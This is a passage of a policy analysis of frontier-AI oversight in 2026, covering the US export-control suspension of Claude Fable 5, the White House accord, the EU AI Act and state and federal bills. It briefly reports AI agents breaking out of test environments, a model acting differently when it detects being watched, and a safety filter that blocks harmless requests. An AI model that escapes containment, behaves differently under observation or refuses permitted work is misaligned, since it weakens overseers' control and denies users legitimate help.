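Normally, the Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled items. A company checks whether its product is on the list and applies for a licence if it needs one, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. Commerce can bypass the list by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular activity now requires a licence.

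Such letters are fairly common in the semiconductor trade, where the department uses them to restrict sales to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

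Mayer Brown reports that the letter relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remain on its website, it said that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power now. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services is also an odd basis for denying access to a programmer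 in Toronto. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority.

Suppose Tern Labs had asked its lawyers in May 2026 whether it could offer Tern-3 to customers abroad. The lawyers would have found the three opinions and probably told Tern to go ahead. They could not have told Tern that passing a government test first would keep it out of trouble, since government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. They also could not have looked up how serious a jailbreak must be before the department acts, because no agreed standard existed.

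Anthropic is now drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. The government could adopt such a scale and publish the score at which it would act, though it would have reason to check a scale written by the companies whose models are covered. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish the technical parameters that worry it as an export control that applies to all developers.

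### The administration's account

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the decision did not go through an interagency review and did not need one, because these letters follow different rules from licence applications. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but insisted that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

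Skipping the review saves time in an emergency because three other departments don't have to be consulted. But it also meant the Commerce Department did not have to convince any of them that its evidence justified taking a product away from hundreds of millions of users. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

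Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that any developer thinking of ignoring the process in the June executive order now knows that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution. The order itself contains no such penalty, but Kessler has now told developers publicly that they might face one if they skip the review.

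### Ball's argument

When President Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued that its voluntary scheme was really an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done*, published on June 26 in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that events had proved him right, because the government had taken Fable 5 off the market and was now limiting GPT-5.6. He thought the main defect was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He concluded that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard that reassured them.

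Ball also described the harm this would do. Developers earn back much of the expense of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasted, hypothetically, 12 weeks, a suspension as long as Fable 5's would take up about a fifth of it. Developers also learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do if only a hundred companies are allowed to use it. Ball feared that limiting frontier models to a few approved users would concentrate power among organisations that already have a lot of it, including the federal government. He accepted that the security concerns were serious, but proposed that licensed private auditors examine the developers instead. He disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in the matter.

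His prediction that the answer would always be "no" was wrong. The government cleared both models after negotiating with their developers. Fable 5 was available again within five days of his essay, and GPT-5.6 was on general release within two weeks, although the White House did not finish its framework until August. His claim about the lack of known requirements has proved more accurate, since even the companies briefed on the August framework were unsure which models it covered.

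It is more doubtful that the executive order created the approval regime. The Commerce Department's letter relied on older export-control powers, which the department would have had without the order. A week before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argued nearly the opposite of Ball in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They warned that without an agreed process, officials would improvise a response under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. Trump had just called off an earlier signing ceremony after Sacks reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing. The department sent its letter ten days after the order was signed, before the framework existed, so the letter fits their warning at least as well as it fits Ball's argument.

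"Approval" fairly describes what happened with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI held back the public release at the government's request until the government agreed to it. The word is harder to apply to every frontier model since. Altman has said that OpenAI did not have to put GPT-6 Astra through the review, and because the framework is secret, it is difficult to check whether other developers felt free to refuse.

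### How developers respond to an unstated trigger

A developer's most predictable response to government pressure is to show the government a model early and negotiate over its release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised expanded early access. Both companies had testing agreements before June, so early contact alone is weak evidence that pressure changed their behavior. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch is better evidence.

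A threat of this kind makes a developer submit its model only if submitting lowers the risk of a shutdown. In the earlier invented example, Tern's riskier model brought a benefit B of 20 from submission, against an expected cost of 30, so Tern held it back. Let S be the cost of a shutdown, q₀ the chance of one if Tern skips the review, and q₁ the chance if it submits. Tern now submits if

B + (q₀ − q₁) × S > C + p × L

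Suppose a shutdown would cost 60, and submitting cuts the chance of one from 50 percent to 25 percent. The left side becomes 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 35, so Tern submits. If the chance is 50 percent either way, the left side stays at 20 and Tern does not submit, however much a shutdown would cost. Kessler's remark to Bera implied that cooperating would reduce the risk, but Anthropic's experience implied that it might not, since the company had worked with government testers and lost its model anyway. A government that wants submissions should promise to discuss problems with cooperating developers before shutting down their models.

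If one report can take a product offline, developers may also become wary of publishing weaknesses or letting outsiders look for them. Public evidence so far suggests that developers are still willing to do both. Anthropic described the Amazon finding in some detail, set up a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5, and promised to report significant ones to the government. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 listed vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. But the public would not know if a company quietly cancelled an outside test, so the concern remains a reasonable conjecture.

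Anthropic did become more cautious in another way, with a new filter that blocks more harmless requests. A developer that does not know the government's limit has reason to block too much. The harmless requests that get blocked often come from programmers trying to fix the same kinds of flaws that attackers look for.

The most serious allegation is that the government treats companies according to their political standing. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the two were fighting over the designation in court. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting the company. The Center for American Progress went further, describing the administration as punishing companies that do not comply with its requests, though it allowed that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

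No public account of the June episode describes Anthropic refusing an earlier request. Two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, which was on better terms with officials. The government made a polite request to OpenAI before its launch and issued an order to Anthropic after its launch, but the difference may only reflect when officials became worried. Political targeting therefore remains conjecture, but it would be hard to disprove because without a published threshold nobody can check whether the government applied the same one to both companies.

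### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI for government testing of its models, but it has not joined the accord's promise on auditors.

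Each signatory committed its company to four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
3. an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls;
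4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces the third commitment, under which the outsider is to judge whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This describes a compliance audit rather than a model test. The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it also applies to models that a company keeps in-house.

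Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies can ignore it without breaking the law. None of the four commitments sets a deadline, requires the company to publish the auditor's findings, or blocks a release if the findings are bad. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to write standards themselves, which carries an antitrust risk. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the developers' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

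The government could still exert pressure indirectly. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter in mid-October. One of its leaders is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Baker Botts, the commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor might therefore face a deception case under existing law, though it would be much harder to pursue a company that openly dropped its promise to hire one.

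The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when members of the force met the six companies. According to the White House statement summarized in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by December 31, 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by the same day. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies have agreed on the minimum standards to audit against. The deadlines let outsiders check whether the companies have kept their commitments, such as hiring an auditor by December 31. Reuters' summary of the statement includes no consequence for a company that misses them.

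## What the laws in force compel

The White House accord is voluntary, so a company that misses its December deadline breaks no law. The European Union, South Korea, China and several US states have enacted binding rules, though most of these rules leave the testing itself to the developer.

Suppose Tern Labs trains Tern-3 with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $1 billion a year and wants customers in all of these places. Its lawyers have to find out what triggers each duty, what it requires, who enforces it and when it starts.

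### The EU's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses the term for large-scale harm that could come from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

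Tern-3 is well above that threshold. Tern must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing it, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. Tern can argue in the notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides.

Article 55 of the Act requires Tern to evaluate its own model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Tern has to attack the model to find weaknesses and keep a record of the tests. It also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack.

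Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the EU AI Act. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), open models can be exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The White House framework does not cover open models at all.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines, began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties started have until August 2027 to comply, so a company may have a new model under the full rules and an older one still in its grace period.

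### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how long they should take. Much of that detail is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on July 10, 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty, and Article 55 requires them to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. If Tern refuses to sign, it must still evaluate Tern-3 and persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

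The Code goes further than the Act on outside evaluation. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, and to completing a full risk assessment before putting the model on the EU market. The outside tests therefore come before release.

Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a signatory can skip the outside test for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would make it more dangerous. This exception makes sense for a small update, but the developer does the comparison itself.

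A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early for qualified ones and could not appoint any. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model helps with biological weapons, and several developers may need those organisations in the same month. Tern could advertise for four weeks, find every qualified evaluator busy, and release Tern-3 relying on its own tests.

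Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists more than 180 signatories to a different code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

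### When the Commission can test a model itself

The AI Office can also run an evaluation of its own. Article 92 of the Act requires it to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and gives it two grounds for acting:

1. The office is checking whether a provider complies with the Act, and the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient.
2. The office is investigating the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

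The words "in particular" make an alert a typical reason for an investigation, but the office can investigate without an alert. An incident or a worrying result published by another evaluator could also prompt an investigation.

Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The EU can thus learn of a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold, or one whose developer never sent a notice.

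Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 limits the panel to 60 experts and requires a simple majority for an alert. A request that the Commission seek information from a provider needs the support of only a third of the members, though the AI Office can turn it down. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has its full 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes and an information request needs 20. The Commission decides whether to use its powers, and even a unanimous alert does not force it to test anything.

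If the Commission goes ahead, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 lets it demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, Tern could read the test questions in the logs and train its next model to answer them well. UK AISI and CAISI have to negotiate for this kind of access.

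The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may leave fewer experts to choose from, since private evaluators such as METR gained much of their experience by working with developers. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

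A provider that refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Tern, the company in the earlier invented example, 3 percent is $30 million. Tern saved $10 million by keeping its riskier model away from evaluators. A $30 million fine outweighs that saving if Tern thinks the chance of having to pay it is more than one in three.

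The Commission can also take a model off the market. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments over the summer, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

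In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence points to a breach of the Act. These measures include keeping a model off the market, so a provider can release a model unless the Commission blocks it. The US Commerce Department did something similar to Fable 5 in June, but the European rules set out the grounds in advance, and a provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

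### The first information requests

The Commission sent model providers its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. One covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 instead reports that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq's account is more detailed, so the number of developers that had to answer questions about safety testing is probably smaller, but the Commission has not named the recipients.

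Arab 48 also reports that Chinese companies received requests. Unlike the White House framework, the Act gives companies that sell in Europe a reason to cooperate, because they could lose that market.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead, because the AI Office also sends simple requests about certain AI systems, which companies may lawfully leave unanswered. Mondaq describes the requests to model providers as binding and warns that ignoring one can bring the same fine as obstructing an evaluation.

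A letter from the AI Office can lead to a model being tested. Article 55 does not oblige Tern to hire outside evaluators, but Tern would rather not tell the AI Office that it has none, which gives it a reason to hire some. If Tern's answers are insufficient, the AI Office has grounds to evaluate Tern-3 itself.

### California and New York: publish and report

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places most of its duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Tern exceeds both thresholds, so it must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.

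EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and notes that legislators removed several testing requirements before SB 53 passed. CSIS found that legislators added a requirement to hire a third-party evaluator in July 2025 but dropped it from the final text. Tern now only has to disclose the extent to which it used third-party evaluators, and it may lawfully report that it used none.

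Some of the law's duties do not depend on a release. Tern must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, by default every three months. This is one of the few requirements in American law that cover unreleased models, though the office receives only a summary, not access to the model.

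The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company of Tern's size may lose more than that from a one-week delay.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's approach as a way to gather evidence. Governments know too little about AI risks to write good detailed rules, and waiting could leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and leaves public bodies to check their claims.

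SB 53's means of checking compliance are so far weaker than its requirements. Officials can read what companies publish, receive incident reports and hear from whistleblowers, but the law gives no state office the right to test a model. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern from January 1, 2027. Its first version would have required third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition, leaving the same duty to disclose as in California. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, faster than California usually requires. RAISE has no whistleblower protections. This matters because the system relies on companies' own accounts, which an employee may be the only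 person able to contradict.

State laws also cover fewer harms than EU law does. CSIS reports that they define catastrophic risk by high thresholds, such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. EU law could therefore require an evaluation of a model that is very good at manipulating voters, even if California law did not require the developer to mention that ability.

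### Illinois: an audit every year

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws but also requires covered developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. CSIS describes this as a hard obligation, and no other state law that has passed contains one like it. A Michigan bill includes a similar duty but is not close to passing.

The audit happens every year, regardless of when a developer releases its models, so it does not give anyone the chance to examine a particular model before it is released. If Tern releases Tern-3 in February 2028 and its auditor starts work in October, the public will already have been using the model for eight months, and Tern may be about to replace it. The audit can still improve how Tern handles its next model, and Tern cannot avoid it by calling a release "experimental" or by keeping a model in-house.

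An audit under the Illinois duty need not involve a model test, though CSIS discusses the duty under the heading of third-party evaluations. How far the auditors go beyond documents and interviews will depend on standards that the profession has barely begun to write.

### California's optional verifiers

California has not made outside testing of AI models compulsory. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit these models. CIO Dive reported that the laws set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits, which could be misread as a requirement.

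SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating a model in California, so using a verifier is optional for Tern.

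The law offers a small reward for being audited. If someone sues Tern over harm that Tern-3 caused, a court can consider that Tern had an audit that met the state's standards, but the audit does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* shows that an early draft offered much more protection. It would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

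The stronger reward, protection from lawsuits, would have attracted more developers to outside testing by raising the benefit B of submitting a model. It would also have encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the protection, which reduced that danger but also removed most of the reason to take part.

AB 1405's binding rule applies to auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering with the state, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts would have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards.

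Payment raises a similar problem. Under SB 813, a verifier can charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Even so, a verifier that hopes Tern will hire it again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Both laws may matter more later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. A legislature that wanted to make audits compulsory would have registered auditors and some agreed methods, and opponents would find it harder to argue that nobody is qualified to do the work.

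### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that meet several conditions, including training compute that passes a threshold the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 operations. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling safety incidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not require an outside evaluator. The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

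In China, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before public launch, under Interim Measures in force since August 15, 2023. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire someone. A 2024 technical standard calls for acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of at least 1,000 questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put questions to companies' models themselves. In practice the filing is a condition of release, but the tests concentrate on political content, discrimination and similar problems in the model's answers, so a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could still pass. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover internal deployment.

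### The laws side by side

| Law | What sets the duty off | What it compels | Outside model test before release? | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notice to the Commission, self-evaluation, incident reports | Not by default. Code signatories promise one, with exceptions | European Commission's AI Office | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
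| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, and for most duties revenue above $500 million | Published framework, report on each new model, incident reports | No. Developers disclose whether they used outsiders | State attorney general | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier model from a large developer | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No. Same disclosure as California | State attorney general | January 1, 2027 |
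| Illinois SB 315 | The calendar, for covered frontier developers | Published framework, annual independent audit | No. The audit is not tied to a release | Illinois authorities | Audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | A verifier's application for designation | Nothing from developers | No. Using a verifier is optional | Government Operations Agency | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | An auditor's offer of a covered audit | Registration and independence rules for auditors | No | Government Operations Agency | January 1, 2029 |
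| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute set by decree, plus other conditions | Risk assessment and management, results sent to the ministry | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | January 22, 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public launch of a service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | In part. Officials review the service, mainly its content | Cyberspace Administration | August 15, 2023 |

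As of December 2026, none of the American, European or Korean statutes makes outside testing of a model a standard condition of release. The EU comes closest, but signing its Code is voluntary and the Commission decides whether to use its power to demand access. China reviews services before launch, but largely for different dangers from those that concern CAISI or UK AISI. If Tern did not sign the Code or offer Tern-3 to the Chinese public, it could release the most capable model in the world without any outside testing and break none of these laws, unless the Commission had demanded access.

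### What each kind of duty rewards

A duty to publish a framework encourages developers to word it cautiously. Suppose Tern's framework said that outside experts would spend four weeks testing every new model for cyberattack skills. Under SB 53, stopping after three weeks could be a violation, while a promise to seek testing "where appropriate" would carry almost no such risk. Tern's lawyers will prefer the vaguer promise, for a reason they did not have when the framework was only a pledge. A state can counter this by specifying how detailed a framework must be, which the Carnegie report lists among the choices California still faces.

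Publication still has some value. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Tern cannot legally claim a test it never ran. If Tern discloses in its report that no outsider evaluated Tern-3, customers no longer have to guess what silence about outside evaluation means, which removes much of the ambiguity in Dye's model.

An auditor needs evidence that Tern followed its procedures, so Tern will produce sign-off forms, test plans and minutes of the meeting that approved the release. Some of this makes the company safer, because a manager who has to sign for a decision is less likely to skip it. But a team with limited time may spend it on the records that the auditor checks instead of following up an engineer's hunch that Tern-3 behaves oddly when it detects that it is being watched. The forms have no place for such a hunch, and Tern would not fail the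 audit for ignoring it.

The Commission's reserve power gives Tern a reason to cooperate. To check Tern's compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself only if the information Tern provides is insufficient, so a full answer to a letter may spare Tern from opening its systems to the Commission's evaluators. The office can also start with a "structured dialogue" about the company's own tests and safeguards. In the terms used earlier for the threat of a shutdown, answering well makes q₁, the chance of intervention if Tern cooperates, clearly lower than q₀, an assurance Anthropic did not have in June.

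The assurance is incomplete because the AI Office can investigate systemic risk even when the provider has been helpful. This limit is sensible, since a cooperative company can still build a dangerous model. The incentive also depends on developers believing that the Commission has the staff to run a difficult evaluation and is willing to restrict a popular American product if the results are bad. The Commission has shown through its first letters that it will ask questions, but developers will learn more about its resolve when one of them gives a poor answer.

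## What pending US proposals would compel

No federal law gives a US agency the European Commission's power to demand access to a model and test it. Between September 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress, AI companies and think tanks proposed several versions of such a power. Most would require some kind of outside evaluation. The proposals differ more in what the government could do after a bad result, from nothing to refusing permission to release the model.

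### Compulsory tests that cannot stop a release

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced one of the earliest of these bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. It would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers' duties would start when they took steps to begin the training run. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified testing, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include a model's code, weights and training data.

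Under the bill, the department would gather evidence on how likely a system is to escape control, help a foreign adversary build weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or deceive the people running it. It would also gather evidence on how likely a system is to erode civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, though it is hard to see how a laboratory would test for those.

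No one could deploy a covered system without taking part in the tests. However, the tests have no pass mark, and the bill gives no official the power to block a model that does badly. The developer gets a formal report on the risks. Even after a report that Tern-3 could shut down a power grid, Tern could release the model the next day. The bill also sets no time limit for the tests and does not explain whether a developer has "participated" before they finish, so long delays could lead to a court dispute between the developer and the department over what the word means.

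The programme would mainly serve to inform Congress. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system based on what it had learned. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

OpenAI's June 2026 framework would also make testing compulsory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. The framework's backstop is legal liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits. If a developer ignored a bad result, an injured person's lawyer might therefore later obtain the report, and the developer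 would know this.

### Private verifiers and a court order

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would license IVOs, the private auditors that California also plans to designate. The draft would require developers to use IVOs, while California's plan would not. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes audits twice a year for large developers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

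*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a supporter's op-ed in the Washington Examiner, calls the verification a crash test of the product rather than a check on whether a lab kept its promises. CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk after working with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

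A president can pressure a department head more easily than a judge, but the usefulness of going to court depends on how much the attorney general has to prove. A model test can show that Tern-3 would help someone attack a hospital's network, but not that anyone is about to try. A court that required proof of a near-term catastrophe would rarely have enough evidence to act before release, when an order would do the most good.

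### A temporary order from the Commerce Secretary

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into a bill in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size:

1. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
2. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
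3. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier. Tern earns $1 billion a year, so it would not need an IVO no matter how dangerous Tern-3 became.

The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Under the bill, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Risk is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, so the standard depends partly on how useful the model is. An IVO could accept a given level of virology skill in a model that designs vaccines but reject it in one that writes advertisements.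 IVOs would propose their own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department would decide whether these were adequate.

Reports come at least every six months. Officials can also order an extra assessment, for example after an incident or a substantial change to a model. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who can then restrict the model in stages:

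1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must disclose the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supports it and decide the case within 30 days.
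3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or once the risk is no longer imminent.

These orders can stop a company from developing a model, using it internally, or releasing it. By default, they also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Anyone who breaks an order can be fined up to $10 million per violation per day and, if the violation is wilful, imprisoned for up to ten years.

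The bill's procedure is much more orderly than the export-control letter of June. Anthropic would have received a preliminary explanation, a description of the danger and a list of conditions for getting its models back. But except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so under this bill the government could repeat it with a provisional order alone, without a judge examining the evidence.

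The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls these orders the exclusive means by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the exclusivity covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. Officials worried about a smaller danger, such as a jailbreak that exposes ordinary software flaws, could still try to use export controls, with fewer procedural steps than for a catastrophic risk.

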